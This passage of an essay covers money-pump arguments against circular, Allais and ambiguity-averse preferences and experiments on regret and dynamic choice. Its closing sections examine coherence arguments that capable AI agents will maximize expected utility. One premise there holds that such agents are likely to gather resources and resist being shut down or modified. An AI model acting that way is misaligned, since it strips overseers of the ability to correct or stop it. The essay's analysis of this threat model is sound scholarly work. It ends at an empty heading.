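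The philosopher Frederic Schick made a similar suggestion in 1986, that the dean's victim might see where the offers were leading and refuse the next one. Schick also pointed out that a person who prefers a less $100 to b might still prefer b to "a less $100, when I could have kept a for free". Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, argued that rationality does not require transitive preferences. He made much the same point about forgone options and added that people must be allowed to revise their preferences.

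Gustafsson replies that seeing where the offers lead doesn't help in the Upfront Money Pump, because that foresight is what makes the person pay. He regards revised preferences as a concession, and the lost chance to keep option a for free as a sunk cost. The sunk-cost objection does not quite fit a person who takes the whole menu into account. They have no special dislike of being exploited, and refuse to pay because other options compare better with everything they could have had.

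### Behaviour without the usual consistency

An agent can always avoid exploitation by refusing every deal, so a useful result must require more than safety. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they called maximal opportunism. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They also found two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, restore a ranking of the options and the sure-thing principle.

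The theorem supports the agents in this section against the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. Critics of these agents also have to defend the extra conditions, as Hammond had to defend tree separability.

In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) proposed a rule called self-regulation. As Gustafsson describes it, an agent should avoid, if it can, any step that might rationally lead to a result it would not have chosen directly from all the available options. Nobody would directly choose option *a* minus $100 when *a* is available for free, so a self-regulating agent refuses to pay in the Upfront Money Pump.

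Gustafsson answers that the argument for paying still applies, because the agent would go on to take *b*, which it likes less than *a* minus $100. Ahmed replied that even if this shows the agent to be irrational, it still isn't exploited. Gustafsson calls the reply irrelevant because he wants to know whether circular preferences are rational, but it is relevant to whether such an agent will lose money.

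Gustafsson therefore designed another money pump to exploit self-regulating agents as well. An independent draw decides which contract the agent will hold before it is determined which of the three states occurs.

| | First result (1/3) | Second result (1/3) | Third result (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting package | a | b | c |
| Same package for $50 | a − $50 | b − $50 | c − $50 |
| Result of the later swaps | c − $100 | a − $100 | b − $100 |

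The agent can pay $50 before the draw to end the bargaining. If it refuses, the trader will offer a $100 swap after the draw, and the agent will accept no matter which contract it holds, since it prefers c to a, a to b and b to c. The bottom row gives the same chances of the same contracts as the middle row but costs $50 more. Gustafsson concludes that the agent should pay the $50. Self-regulation doesn't forbid this, because the agent would not have chosen either row directly when the free package was available.

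The argument relies on the same dominance principle as Gustafsson's pump against the Allais preferences. Regret-averse people do not accept this principle. They care which results are paired with each other, so they compare the two rows column by column. In the first column, c less $100 beats a less $50 by about 3.80 to 2.21, and the other columns give the same scores. Regret-averse people therefore refuse the first offer, pay $100 for the later swap, and even prefer the bottom row to the free package. So Gustafsson's pump can work against a self-regulating agent that accepts his principle, but regret-averse people pay for a different reason and think the swap was worth the money.

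### Paying to avoid news

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extended the upfront design to agents with Ellsberg preferences. Suppose an agent would rather bet that a fair coin lands heads than that extraterrestrial life exists, and would rather bet that the coin lands tails than that no such life exists. Someone then offers to tell the agent whether the two facts match, meaning that the coin landed heads and there is extraterrestrial life, or it landed tails and there is none.

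If the agent learns that the facts match, the bets on heads and on life pay the same, and so do the bets on tails and on no life. If it learns that they don't match, the bet on heads pays the same as the bet on no life, and the bet on tails pays the same as the bet on life. The agent must then find the bet on life at least as good as the bet on heads, or the reverse. If it finds life at least as good as heads, it does so after either piece of news, even though it started out preferring heads. If it finds heads at least as good as life, it finds no life at least as good as tails after either piece of news, even though it started out preferring tails.

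To profit from the reversal, the trader gives the agent the bet it prefers at the start, less a small amount. The agent can pay a little more to skip the news and keep this bet. If it doesn't pay, it will hear the news and can then swap to the other bet for free. It can predict that it will swap whatever it hears. Because it still prefers its current bet, it pays, although it could have kept that bet for free by refusing the swap.

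Elga and Gustafsson rely on a condition they call Learning Elimination rather than on the sure-thing principle, which their opponents already reject. Under this condition, once an agent learns that some states are ruled out, its preferences no longer depend on what its bets would have paid in those states. If a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500 and you learn that it was 5 or 18, you need only compare what your tickets pay on those two numbers.

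Machina's agent, which keeps counting the risks it has already run, rejects this condition, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The condition seems easier to accept for someone comparing two lottery tickets than for the mother whose coin has picked Abbie, since for her the result is fair because the toss could have gone the other way. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that critics have raised many objections to inferring that an agent is irrational because it can be exploited, and they don't try to answer those objections.

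### What is wrong with paying

A money pump can support three different criticisms of an agent: that the agent loses money, that it chooses something worse by its own preferences, and that its preferences are defective even if nobody ever exploits them.

Losing money is not irrational in itself. Gustafsson sees no special connection between money and rationality, and thinks people can rationally give money away if they don't prefer having more of it. The regret-averse person who pays $100 to swap contracts gets the same chances of the same prizes, so someone who cares only about money would consider the swap a pure loss. But the buyer also cares how the new contract compares with the one they gave up, and considers it better in that respect.

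The complaint about choosing badly is harder to answer. Rabinowicz's *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* describes arguments of this kind as attempts to show that an agent will act to its own guaranteed disadvantage. The person who compares two results at a time in the Upfront Money Pump does this. They think the first payment is worth making because they would otherwise end up with b. But they also prefer a to a less $100, and refusing every offer would have left them with a. So thinking the payment worthwhile doesn't answer the complaint if that judgment depends only on what they expect to do later.

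An agent can do badly in this way even if nobody takes its money. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a series of choices in which an agent holds a and can swap it for b, then b for c, then c for a plus a bonus. Suppose the bonus is $100 in every state. An agent that compares two results at a time would keep c at the last step, so it would keep b at the second, and so it keeps a at the first. It could have had a and an extra $100 by accepting every swap. An agent that counts the whole menu accepts them all. With the whole menu counted, a plus $100 scores 1.63 and c scores 1.19, although the agent would take c in a fresh choice between those two.

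Gustafsson objects only to paying an exploiter for something one could have kept for free. Missing a bonus is not a sign of irrationality on this view, because clearly rational people can be forced to miss one. For example, a trader might offer you a little more money at every step, without end, but take it all back and charge a fee if you never stop. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by waiting one step longer.

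The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known version of the objection that does not depend on an exploiter. He wrote that an agent open to bets that guarantee a loss has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". This objection applies even though swindlers are rare and the agent can refuse to deal with them. In 2013 Gustafsson made a similar argument about circular preferences. A person with such preferences who must choose once from a, b and c will always prefer another option to the one they chose.

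Levy's point about choices from three options answers Gustafsson's version. The person who counts the whole menu gives a, b and c equal scores when they are the only options, so they can take any of them without wishing they had taken another. Lewis's version requires the agent to value the same thing in two ways, but someone who cares about forgone options can deny that taking a instead of b is the same as taking a instead of c.

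An agent may also think a payment worth making in a stronger sense. A commenter in the forum discussion *A confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent that is content to go from A to B to C and back for ever. It may like that whole history, in which case its preferences over histories need not be circular. Gustafsson's principle against paying an exploiter applies only to someone who would rather have kept what they had for free, so it does not apply to this agent. A child who buys a carousel ride also gets off where they got on, with less money, and nobody calls the child irrational. The child would refuse an offer to keep the money and stand still, whereas the person in the Upfront Money Pump would rather get option a for free, with no further offers to come, than pay $100 for it.

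## What experiments show about regret and history in human choice

Experimenters have looked since the 1980s for people who choose as regret theory predicts and have found very few. People do make the Allais choices, but how often they do depends a good deal on how the experimenter presents the problem.

### How common the Allais choices are

After Savage gave his answers in Paris, Allais put similar questions to colleagues and students. About 65% of them chose as Savage had at first, according to an article by the economist Bertrand Munier quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. Many later experimenters found the same pattern. Starmer (2000) points out in his review of this work, *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, that most people who depart from expected utility in these problems do so in the same direction, which random mistakes would not explain.

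The pattern does not appear in every experiment. The economists Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". In the summary that Conversable Economist quotes, they say it is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the highest one, and when participants are shown each lottery as a list of prizes and probabilities. They say it is likely to reverse when the highest and lowest prizes of the risky lotteries are equally probable.

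The reversal is a problem for explanations of the Allais choices that appeal to what might have been. A person who hates having refused a sure prize has a reason to avoid the gamble in the first problem but not in the second, so this dislike can produce the Allais pattern but never its opposite. Regret aversion has the same limitation when separate draws settle the lotteries.

Starmer also reports that people come closer to expected utility when every prize is possible under both lotteries. Most violations involve a lottery in which some prize is impossible or nearly so. This fits Allais's idea that certainty has a value of its own. It also fits theories in which people give too much weight to small probabilities, and those theories don't require people to care about the option they turned down.

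### Splitting an event in two

Regret theory differs from these rivals because it predicts that choices depend on the coupling. In early tests, changing the coupling while keeping each lottery's chances the same shifted people's choices as the theory predicted. But experimenters usually show the lotteries in a table with one column for each combination of results, so changing the coupling often changes the number of columns. Yudkowsky's second problem needs three columns if a single ticket settles both lotteries and four if they have separate draws. With four columns, the $27,000 prize of option 2B appears twice instead of once. Someone who gives a prize more weight because it fills more columns will therefore move towards 2B, just as a regret-averse person would.

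Starmer and Sugden tested the two explanations separately in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993). They concluded that most of the apparent regret effects in earlier experiments came from event splitting, in which an outcome gains weight because the display divides its probability among several events. Some effect of the coupling remained in their data but was not statistically significant, and they thought other problems might show it more clearly. In *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995), Humphrey ran a similar experiment and found no coupling effect once he had controlled for the display.

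Starmer recounts an example from Tversky and Kahneman that shows how much the display of options can affect people's choices. Participants chose between two boxes of coloured marbles, and 90% of the marbles in each box paid nothing.

| | Winning colours | Losing colours |
|---|---|---|
| Box C | 6% win $45, 1% win $30 | 3% lose $15 |
| Box D | 7% win $45 | 1% lose $10, 2% lose $15 |

Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two lotteries, C and D, whose payoffs depended on colour. D is better because it replaces a $30 win with a $45 win and a $15 loss with a $10 loss. Yet 58% of participants chose C, which has two winning colours and one losing colour. When Tversky and Kahneman described both lotteries using the same five colours, so that the better lottery paid at least as much on every colour, all 88 participants given this version chose it.

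In *Salience or event-splitting?*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) examined this concern in the Allais choices, in an experiment with 296 students in Beijing. For 149 of them, the number of columns changed with the coupling, as in earlier studies. The other 147 always saw five columns. In one of the three sets of problems, the second problem had the same probabilities as Yudkowsky's second problem, with prizes of 125 and 120 in an experimental currency. The five-column group saw it like this:

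| | 11.22% | 21.78% | 44.22% | 21.78% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier lottery | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer lottery, same draw | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Safer lottery, separate draws | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Each participant compared the riskier lottery with one version of the safer lottery at a time. Both versions show the prize of 120 in three columns of the same sizes, so they differ only in the coupling. The squared regret function used earlier predicts the Allais choices in all three sets of problems when the draws are separate, and in none when there is a single draw.

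For this group, the next table shows the percentage who made the Allais choices minus the percentage who made the reverse choices.

| | Same draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 16% | 27% |
| Second set | 11% | 9.5% |
| Third set | 16% | 3% |

The coupling had the effect regret theory predicts in the first set, no clear effect in the second and the opposite effect in the third. Its average effect was close to zero. Moving to separate draws increased the Allais pattern by about 34 percentage points more in the group whose columns also changed.

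The figures for a single draw matter for the dispute between Savage and Allais because these participants saw something very like Savage's table, and an excess of 11% to 16% of them still made the Allais choices. Regret theory cannot explain these choices. A dislike of refusing a certain prize can, but that dislike should not depend on the coupling either, and it does not explain the drop from 16% to 3% in the third set.

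Splitting an event does not always change how people value a lottery. In an experiment described in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), Bernheim and Sprenger asked people to value lotteries one at a time. People gave essentially the same valuations when a 60% chance of a prize was shown as two 30% chances of the same prize. People may therefore be more sensitive to splitting when they compare two lotteries column by column.

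### Options with the same chances

Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) used a more sensitive test in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, with the same structure as the choice between a and b in the three-state example. A regret-averse person prefers a, and someone who cares only about their own chances is indifferent, so the test should detect even a faint concern with the forgone prize.

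Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, reports one laboratory experiment and two online ones, with 919 participants in all. Overall, participants leaned slightly towards b, the option that wins more often. Sorting them by their patterns of choice showed that most did not respond to the coupling at all. About 17% consistently took the option that wins more often, even when the other had a bonus added to every prize. Virtually nobody consistently chose as regret theory predicts.

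Some participants learned the result immediately after choosing, which made no difference. This counts against Sugden's defence of regret theory, according to which people choose in order to avoid a bad feeling they expect. Someone who expected to learn the result at once should have had a stronger reason to avoid that feeling.

The 17% are still a problem for transitivity. If they choose the same way between b and c and between c and a, their preferences form the regret-averse person's cycle in reverse. They also gave up money to get the option they preferred. A trader could try the Upfront Money Pump on them with the contracts in the opposite order.

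The layout of the table alone seems to sway some of these people. In one version of the experiment, the two options paid the same amount in every state, apart from any bonus, but the table put different amounts above each other. About 9% of participants still consistently favoured the option that won in more columns. In another version, the amounts in each column matched, and participants could compare the prizes only by working out which ones went together. The figure in that version was 22%.

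People do pay attention to forgone results when they judge somebody else. In another of Loewenfeld's experiments, one participant chose between two lotteries for another, who saw the choice and the result and then decided whether to pay a bonus. One lottery had better chances, but the other could pay more in two of the three states. The participants who awarded the bonuses very often took the lottery with better chances when choosing for themselves. Yet many paid the bonus only if the chosen lottery had paid more than the other would have, which made it profitable to choose the lottery they did not want. Forgone results had much more effect on their bonuses than on their own choices.

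### The search for circular choices

Regret theory also predicts circular choices among more ordinary gambles. The following example has the same form as one of Starmer's, but the amounts are invented. The three states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $16 | $0 | $0 |
| Better odds | $9 | $9 | $0 |
| Sure thing | $6 | $6 | $6 |

With squared differences, a regret-averse person prefers the better odds to the long shot (81 to 49), the sure thing to the better odds (36 to 18), and the long shot to the sure thing (100 to 72).

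Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found circles of this kind in experiments published in 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 study, people's choices formed a circle about 20% of the time. That rate alone is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for each of the three choices would produce a circle 25% of the time. The better evidence was that circles in the direction regret theory predicts outnumbered those in the other direction.

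Event splitting could also explain this, and so could the way the experimenters framed the choices, as Humphrey noted. In the example above, the better-odds option's prize appears in two columns and the long shot's in only one. Starmer and Sugden therefore ran the tests again in 1998. According to Starmer, they found the circles again but could rule out several explanations, including regret theory's. Other researchers have since argued that the circles in such experiments came from random inconsistencies in people's choices.

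A defender of regret theory could still object that the experimenters had picked the wrong amounts. People differ in their utility functions and sensitivity to regret, so prizes that produce circular choices in one person may not do so in another. *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) addressed this objection by measuring the utility function and regret sensitivity of each of 54 students in Rotterdam.

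The experimenters first found a series of amounts, starting at €20, that were equally spaced in utility for each student. For the average student, the series was roughly €20, €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90. They then measured how strongly each student reacted to larger differences. After excluding four students who seemed confused, they classified 35 of the remaining 50 as regret-averse. Finally, they used each student's amounts to build 14 sets of three lotteries. With the average amounts, one set would have looked like this.

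| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €76 | €76 | €46 |
| B | €46 | €90 | €61 |
| C | €61 | €61 | €76 |

Option A is better than B by two steps in one state and worse by one step in the other two. The same holds for B compared with C and for C compared with A, so a regret-averse student should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Hardly any students chose in the circle that regret theory predicts. Averaged over the 14 sets, about 4% did, and about 6% chose in the opposite circle. Circles made up between 6% and 20% of the answers, depending on the set. Simulated students who followed regret theory but sometimes made mistakes produced circles more than 25% of the time, and about half the time under realistic assumptions. So mistakes are not a good explanation of why the real students produced so few.

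If most of these students were regret-averse by the earlier measure but did not choose accordingly, the experiment does not show what that measure had picked up. Loewenfeld suspects the method, because each question used the participant's previous answers, and a participant who noticed this could improve later lotteries by exaggerating their answers. Baillon and colleagues repeated the first question at the end to check for this and found no sign of it. But a later team that used the method with online workers did not find the same regret aversion.

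Baillon and colleagues found that prospect theory predicted the students' choices better. In the newer form of the theory, the weight of a prize depends on how it ranks among the other prizes in the same lottery, not on what a rejected lottery would have paid. This is closer to Allais's view that the value of a winning ticket can depend on what the other tickets pay. People who follow prospect theory can still rank lotteries transitively, so the money pumps against circular preferences do not apply to them. Gustafsson's pump against the Allais choices still applies if they meet its other assumptions.

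### Choosing before and after the news

A person who makes the Allais choices and faces them in stages must either change their mind after the first stage or let a danger that has passed affect what they choose now. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden tested which of the two happens in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998). They used a choice like the one between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and a second choice in which each option was a quarter as likely to pay.

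In one experiment, different groups faced different versions of the problem. The first group had to survive a lottery before choosing between the sure prize and the gamble. The second had to choose before the lottery which of the two they would take if they survived. The third chose between the same two options without running any risk first. The difference between the first two groups' choices was statistically significant, but the difference between the first and third groups' choices was not. This suggests that having to commit before the lottery affected people's choices, while having survived a risk made little difference.

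This result is evidence against Machina's theory as an account of behaviour, because Machina's agent would make the same choice before and after the lottery. It is better evidence that tree separability describes how people choose. But each person answered only one version, so the experiment compares groups and does not show anyone changing their mind.

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, asked the same people twice, using a version of the Ellsberg urn. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. In each half, 33 cards were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow. Participants did not know how many were blue, but they knew the number was the same in both halves.

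Participants bet on the colour of a card, choosing one colour in case the card was odd and one in case it was even, and could win €10. Betting on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mix, while betting on red in both cases wins on 66. So a person who dislikes unknown chances should prefer the blue and yellow bet. But if they then learn that the card is odd, blue has an unknown chance of winning, which could be as low as 1%, while red has a 33% chance.

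Another recruit, who placed no bets, had filled the bag and drawn the card. This recruit then announced whether the card was odd or even, and the participants chose again. They had also bet on a similar bag of 100 unnumbered cards, which showed how they chose without that history. Changing colour after the announcement violates dynamic consistency, and making a second choice that differs from the bet on the unnumbered bag violates tree separability.

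| | Participants | Broke dynamic consistency | Broke tree separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to unknown chances | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| Neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |

The people with Ellsberg preferences broke dynamic consistency nearly twice as often as separability. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it probably understates how often people change their minds, because many participants bet on red from the start and had no reason to switch after the news. That bet is slightly worse than the split bet but easier to understand. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who split their bet, 17 switched to red and 4 kept their colour.

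People who violated separability may not have been following a principle. Those who were neutral towards unknown chances violated it almost as often as those who were not, and neither regret nor a risk already run would give them a reason to. Some people may also have expected the person who filled the second bag to choose a different mix from the person who filled the first.

An earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), which asked people only to imagine the news, gave similar results. In both studies, 73% of participants satisfied separability. If bets on red from the start do not count as consistent, 39% satisfied dynamic consistency in the later study and 32% in the earlier one.

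Bleichrodt and colleagues did not tell participants in advance that they would choose again, so the 17 people who switched could not look ahead and avoid the news, or make a firm plan as McClennen recommends. They resemble the buyer in the previous section who treats each morning's offer as a new problem. Switching cost them only about five cents in expected winnings. People might behave differently if they had more money at stake and knew about the second choice in advance.

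Experiments with single choices also bear on Gul and Lantto's condition that people should keep to their plan when they have neither lost nor gained anything along the way. For agents with a single ranking of lotteries, this condition is equivalent to betweenness. Starmer reports considerable evidence that people violate betweenness, so a theory that describes real people probably cannot include both the condition and a single ranking.

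### Whether people stand by their choices

Savage changed his answers after seeing his table. To find out whether other people would too, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had students make the Allais and Ellsberg choices and then read arguments for and against Savage's axiom. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they reported that most of the students who had violated the axiom kept their answers.

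Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked participants, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included transitivity and independence, along with contrary rules to check that participants were not just agreeing to everything. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, they were shown the conflict and could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Many had wanted to follow the standard axioms, and many of them changed their choices to fit.

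Slovic and Tversky's students read the argument for the axiom, along with Allais's argument against it, after they had made their choices, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants committed to a rule stated in general terms before they knew which choices it would require. It is easier to agree that adding the same chance of the same prize to two options should not matter than to accept that one should therefore take 2A.

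Coherence arguments are meant to show that people who violate the axioms are making a mistake by their own standards. A participant who sees the conflict and gladly changes a choice has made such a mistake, and Savage's comparison with the car radio seems right for that person. But the experiment does not show that someone who keeps the Allais choices is making the same mistake. People may also change their choices because the experimenter's rule sounds authoritative, or keep them because they have not understood it.

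We also cannot settle what is rational by counting how many people choose it. Most people chose the worse box of marbles, but nobody defends that choice by its popularity, because everyone chose the better box when they could see that it was better. The Allais choices are easier to defend, since some people keep making them with the table in front of them. Allais wanted to observe only people whom everyone regards as rational, but to pick them we would already have to agree on whether their choices between lotteries count against their rationality.

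People who accept a rule can also differ on what it applies to. Someone can sincerely endorse independence and still keep the Allais choices because they count having turned down a sure prize as part of the outcome. Choices between money lotteries cannot distinguish this person from someone who is confused, though Dreier's questions about imaginary comparisons might.

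## What follows for capable artificial agents

Gustafsson's arguments concern which preferences are rational. AI safety researchers use similar arguments to predict how very capable machines will behave, which is a different kind of claim. A machine could still have irrational preferences, just as people do.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the prediction in 2007 and 2008, while writing about self-improving AI systems. He held that a system must act as if it maximizes expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities", which "cause it to lose resources without benefit" (quoted in *There are no coherence theorems*). In one of his examples, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them. Yudkowsky speaks of dominated strategies instead of vulnerabilities, and the argument runs as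 follows.

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least some situation.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So it will be possible to represent such agents as maximizing expected utility.
4. Agents of this kind are likely to pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down or modified.

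The last step is why the argument matters for safety, and it needs support of its own.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He claims only that a powerful machine will look coherent to us, because we won't notice mistakes too subtle for the machine to avoid. This qualification doesn't cover the Allais choices, because anyone can follow the arithmetic of the switch game. A powerful machine that paid a penny to move the switch and another to move it back would be a clear counterexample to his claim.

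He also considers someone who chooses the sure prize because they enjoy feeling certain. He accepts that such feelings can be worth something and don't fit the expected utility formalism. But the feeling lasts a minute, and the person may be giving up a good chance of several million dollars for it. He thinks choosing for the sake of a feeling could be sensible when buying a stuffed animal, but probably not when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. That is sound advice for many people, but it is a judgment about what is worth wanting, and a machine could be very capable without sharing it.

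### Coarse outcomes and whole histories

Suppose an AI system has to allocate the kidney in Diamond's example, and would pay $10 to toss a fair coin rather than simply give the kidney to Ann or to Bob. If outcomes record only who gets the kidney and how much money is left, no utility function fits this preference. The system wants the fair toss more than the $10, so paying doesn't leave it worse off by its own preferences, even though the payment looks like a dominated strategy because the system could have given the kidney to the same patient for free. Making the system more intelligent would not give it a reason to stop paying for the toss.

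We can instead let outcomes include whole histories. The system then maximizes expected utility, but so does everything else. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a simple construction in 2018. Take any agent, and write down what it would do after every possible sequence of events. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

U(history) = 1 if the agent always does what is written down, and 0 otherwise.

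Suppose a utility function assigns 1, its maximum, to whatever the agent would do in each situation. The agent is then certain to get the maximum utility. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes expected utility, and so does an Allais chooser who pays both pennies. We must already know what the agent would do in every situation to write the function down, so it can't help us predict anything. Two agents that have behaved identically until today but will behave differently tomorrow each have such a function.

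Thornley made the same point in reply to a commenter who said that decision theory deals only with outward behaviour. His example is an advanced agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it should change its behaviour, but if they are about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Thornley concludes that we can't predict anything from a coherence argument until we say what the agent's preferences are about.

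The obvious repair is to let the utility function depend only on the state of the world, and not on how the world got there. Paying for a series of trades that leaves the agent where it started is then a mistake again. Shah accepts this, but points out that the restriction comes from an intuition about what AI systems will want and not from the mathematics. He also doubts that the restriction is strict enough unless we describe states very coarsely. A full description of the present would include every record of the offers an agent has refused, so an agent could care about those offers by caring about the records.

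A preference for simple utility functions looks more promising. The philosopher Adam Bales, who assessed the whole argument in 2023, suggests that capable systems may be best described by fairly simple functions, perhaps because these are easier to compute with. That would exclude most functions built by Shah's method, which can be as complicated as the agent's entire behaviour. It would not exclude regret or a dislike of refusing a sure prize, because the squared regret rule fits on one line and "subtract 0.4 for winning nothing after refusing a sure prize" is hardly longer. So simplicity can restore predictions, but not the prediction that agents will ignore what might have been.

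Bales also notes that anyone who wants to restrict the utility function must already know a good deal about the system's goals. That knowledge may be more useful than the conclusion that the system maximizes expected utility.

### The theorem that nobody has proved

Thornley mainly attacks the first premise. He objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, and the same objection applies to Savage's theorem and to Bolker's theorem about Jeffrey's theory. Dutch book arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's theorem assumes completeness. Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

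Thornley also offers a counterexample to the premise, an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose the agent has the Fabergé egg from his earlier example and can swap it for the wedding album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference in either swap, so it might make both and end up a dollar poorer. It can prevent this with a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having turned down the egg, it keeps the album. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can use backward induction.

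The policy violates tree separability, because what the agent does with the album depends on the egg it gave up. Gustafsson treats separability as a requirement of rationality, but the argument about AI depends on the prediction that advanced agents will ignore the parts of a decision tree they can no longer reach. Thornley finds this prediction easy to doubt, since ignoring those parts exposes the agent to a loss. An agent could therefore have a practical reason to let forgone options influence its choices, even if it doesn't care about them for their own sake.

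This does not help the Allais chooser much, because at 12:05 they prefer setting A, and a policy of staying with B would require them to act against that preference. The policy also had a problem with cases involving luck. Suppose an agent turns down a sure $50 for a gamble, wins nothing, and is then offered $49. As first stated, the policy forbids taking the $49, because it is worse than the $50 already refused. When a commenter raised this problem, Thornley limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier option was refused. The first roll in the switch game resolves some uncertainty, so the limited policy no longer applies. Thornley's agent refutes the first premise as a general claim but does not show that an agent can safely violate independence, for which Machina's agent is better evidence.

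Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent whose actual choices are incoherent but not dominated. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences cannot. This is correct, but Yudkowsky had asked for a case described by the agent's behavior, and the exchange ended without one that satisfied him.

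Other commenters argued that the policy gradually turns the agent into an expected utility maximizer. Once it has chosen the egg over the album, it must act as if it prefers the egg to a slightly damaged album, and each further choice settles more comparisons. Thornley agreed that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but said this might take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter pointed out that remembering every refused option uses resources, and that an agent can't always refuse what another agent wants, as when a wolf wants to eat a sheep.

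Thornley made a concession that matters more for regret. He had assumed that agents know in advance which trades they will be offered, which is a fair assumption for judging whether a preference is irrational. He later became less sure that it is reasonable for predicting what advanced AI will do. Without it, simple money pumps against circular preferences work again. The buyer who lost $300 to a trader's unexpected morning offers had circular preferences.

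### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

The argument for the second premise relies on the work that goes into making a system capable. Developers will fix or discard systems that perform badly, and an exploitable system seems likely to perform badly. Bales thinks this gives the premise some support but falls well short of establishing it.

One of Bales's reasons is that an agent loses money to a money pump only if someone operates it, and a trader would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. Consistent preferences would not protect the agent from lies, threats or better-informed investors either, so developers might do more good by improving its understanding of finance. Perfect consistency is also hard to compute for an agent that represents the world in detail. Bales compares such agents to company boards. A board that decides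 by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if every member's preferences are transitive, yet boards in competitive markets still decide by vote.

He concludes that development will push AI systems towards an approximation of expected utility maximization, especially in situations that arise often and carry a serious risk of exploitation. He also notes that no one has a money pump against violations of continuity, so even an agent that nobody could exploit might not satisfy all four axioms.

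Bales may underestimate the risk for widely used systems. A swindler has to guess a stranger's preferences, but anyone with access to an AI model can question a copy of it for as long as they like and then try the same series of offers on every other copy. A company that lets such a model spend money would want to fix a circular preference quickly.

Self-improvement does not clearly lead to expected utility either. Bales imagines a system with circular preferences designing its successor. If the successor's preferences are transitive, the successor will sometimes pay to swap an option for one the original likes less, so the original has a reason not to build it that way. Similarly, the Allais chooser prefers 2B before noon but expects to abandon it later. If it could edit its own program, the most direct solution would be to move the switch to B and make itself leave it there, which removes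 the inconsistency over time but keeps the Allais preferences. The penalty Gustafsson would attach to binding oneself might be close to zero for a program.

### What training would have to reward

Whether an artificial agent cares about forgone options may depend less on theorems than on how its developers score its behaviour. Suppose they train it on Yudkowsky's game, and the reward is the money it has at the end, averaged over many runs. Leaving the switch at A earns $8,160 on average and leaving it at B earns $8,910, while moving it back and forth only costs pennies. If training works, the agent chooses B before noon and keeps it at 12:05. The Allais pattern disappears because the reward depends only on the final sum. (So does any caution about money. A reward that grew more slowly than the money could make the agent prefer A throughout, which would be just as consistent.)

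A different reward could preserve dependence on history. For example, human raters might read the full record of what an assistant did and mark it down for tossing a coin a second time because it disliked the first result. The assistant would then get more reward for accepting the first result, as Machina's mother does, and more training would make it better at doing so.

Some rewards would even train an agent to make circular choices. In the three-state example, b pays more than a in two of the three states, as does c against b and a against c. Suppose an agent trades against a rival and gets one point whenever it earns more than the rival, by any margin. Its best choice is b against a rival holding a, c against b, and a against c, so after training it would choose in a circle and earn the highest possible reward. Koch and colleagues would say that it maximizes the expected utility of outcomes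 that include the rival's result. A trader who charged it cash for swaps could still leave it poorer, but its training would not have penalized that.

Training also has little direct influence on situations it never includes. An agent that learned to be consistent about small sums could still make the Allais choices over a merger or a medical decision, and its developers would not know unless they tested for this.

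### What experiments on language models measure

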